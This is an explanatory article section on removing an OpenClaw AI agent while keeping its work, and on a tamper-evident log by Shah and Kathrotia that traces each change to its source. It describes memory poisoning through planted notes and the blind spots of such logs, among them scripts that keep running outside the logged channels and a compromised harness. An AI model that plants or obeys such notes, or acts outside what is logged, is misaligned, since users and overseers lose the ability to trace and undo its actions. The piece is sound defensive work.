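Removing an agent but keeping its finished work requires someone to separate that work from everything else. OpenClaw's default layout makes this harder because the workspace that holds the agent's memory is also the default folder for its file tools. If the user asks for a report without naming a folder, the agent may save it beside `MEMORY.md`. Deleting the workspace would then destroy the report, while keeping it would preserve any notes an attacker had planted in the agent's memory.

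A better layout would put finished work in the user's folders, memory in a separate folder that the user can review, and everything else in an environment that is safe to delete. Removing the agent would then be nearly as simple as removing a portable application, except that the user would still have to review the memory and revoke the access held by outside services. This layout still wouldn't separate good changes from bad ones within a single file, such as a program that both the agent and the user have edited.

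### A log that the agent can't change

A log that links each change to the run that made it would help with this sorting. The user could look up what a run changed, keep the report, remove the note and look for later actions that relied on it.

An OpenClaw agent without a sandbox can reach files outside its workspace. The best guide to any cleanup needed there is the agent's conversation transcripts, which record its tool calls and their results. The transcripts are in the state directory, so a user who deletes that directory first loses them.

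Shah and Kathrotia propose keeping a log in a separate store that the agent can't modify. The harness writes a record whenever information moves, for example when the agent reads a web page, saves a memory or changes a file. Each record identifies what went in, what came out and which approval applied. It also contains a hash of the previous record, so someone checking the log can detect a missing or altered entry.

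In the printer example, the log would connect the invoice to the note and the note to the shop's page. The user could delete the note and find every other session that had loaded it. This would work only if the agent kept the link to the source when it condensed its notes. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests of 49 combinations of memory system and model, 48 of which kept a claim but dropped the limits that its source had placed on using it.

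They tested their log on 240 runs, half of which contained a planted fault:

| What the log recorded | Faults detected | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| All transfers | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| All transfers, but without links between inputs and outputs | Not reported | 48.3% |

The full log raised no false alarms in the fault-free runs. These results show that the links are useful, but they probably overstate how well the log would work in practice, because the same researchers designed the log and chose the faults. The researchers say the log still needs testing with live models on production systems. It takes little storage, about half a megabyte for a thousand text records, although screenshots would take far more.

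Such a log would still miss some changes. If the agent starts a script that keeps running on its own, the harness records the command but may not record every file the script later changes. Shah and Kathrotia list actions outside the logged channels as an unsolved problem, along with attackers who flood the harness with events. Their design also assumes that nobody has compromised the harness.

The log can't show what happened after information left the machine. It might record that the agent sent the invoice, but not who copied it afterwards. The log also doesn't reverse any changes. To restore a setting, the user needs the old value, so the log has to store it or point to a backup.

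Finally, the log itself is left behind, and it may contain private information. Shah and Kathrotia want to keep the relevant history for as long as any memory derived from it exists. Ding and colleagues point out that a log nobody can alter conflicts with a user's request to delete their data. One compromise is to keep only coded identifiers in the permanent log and put the full text in a separate store that the user can erase. The user would need to finish the cleanup before erasing that text, because the identifiers alone wouldn't show what the agent had written.
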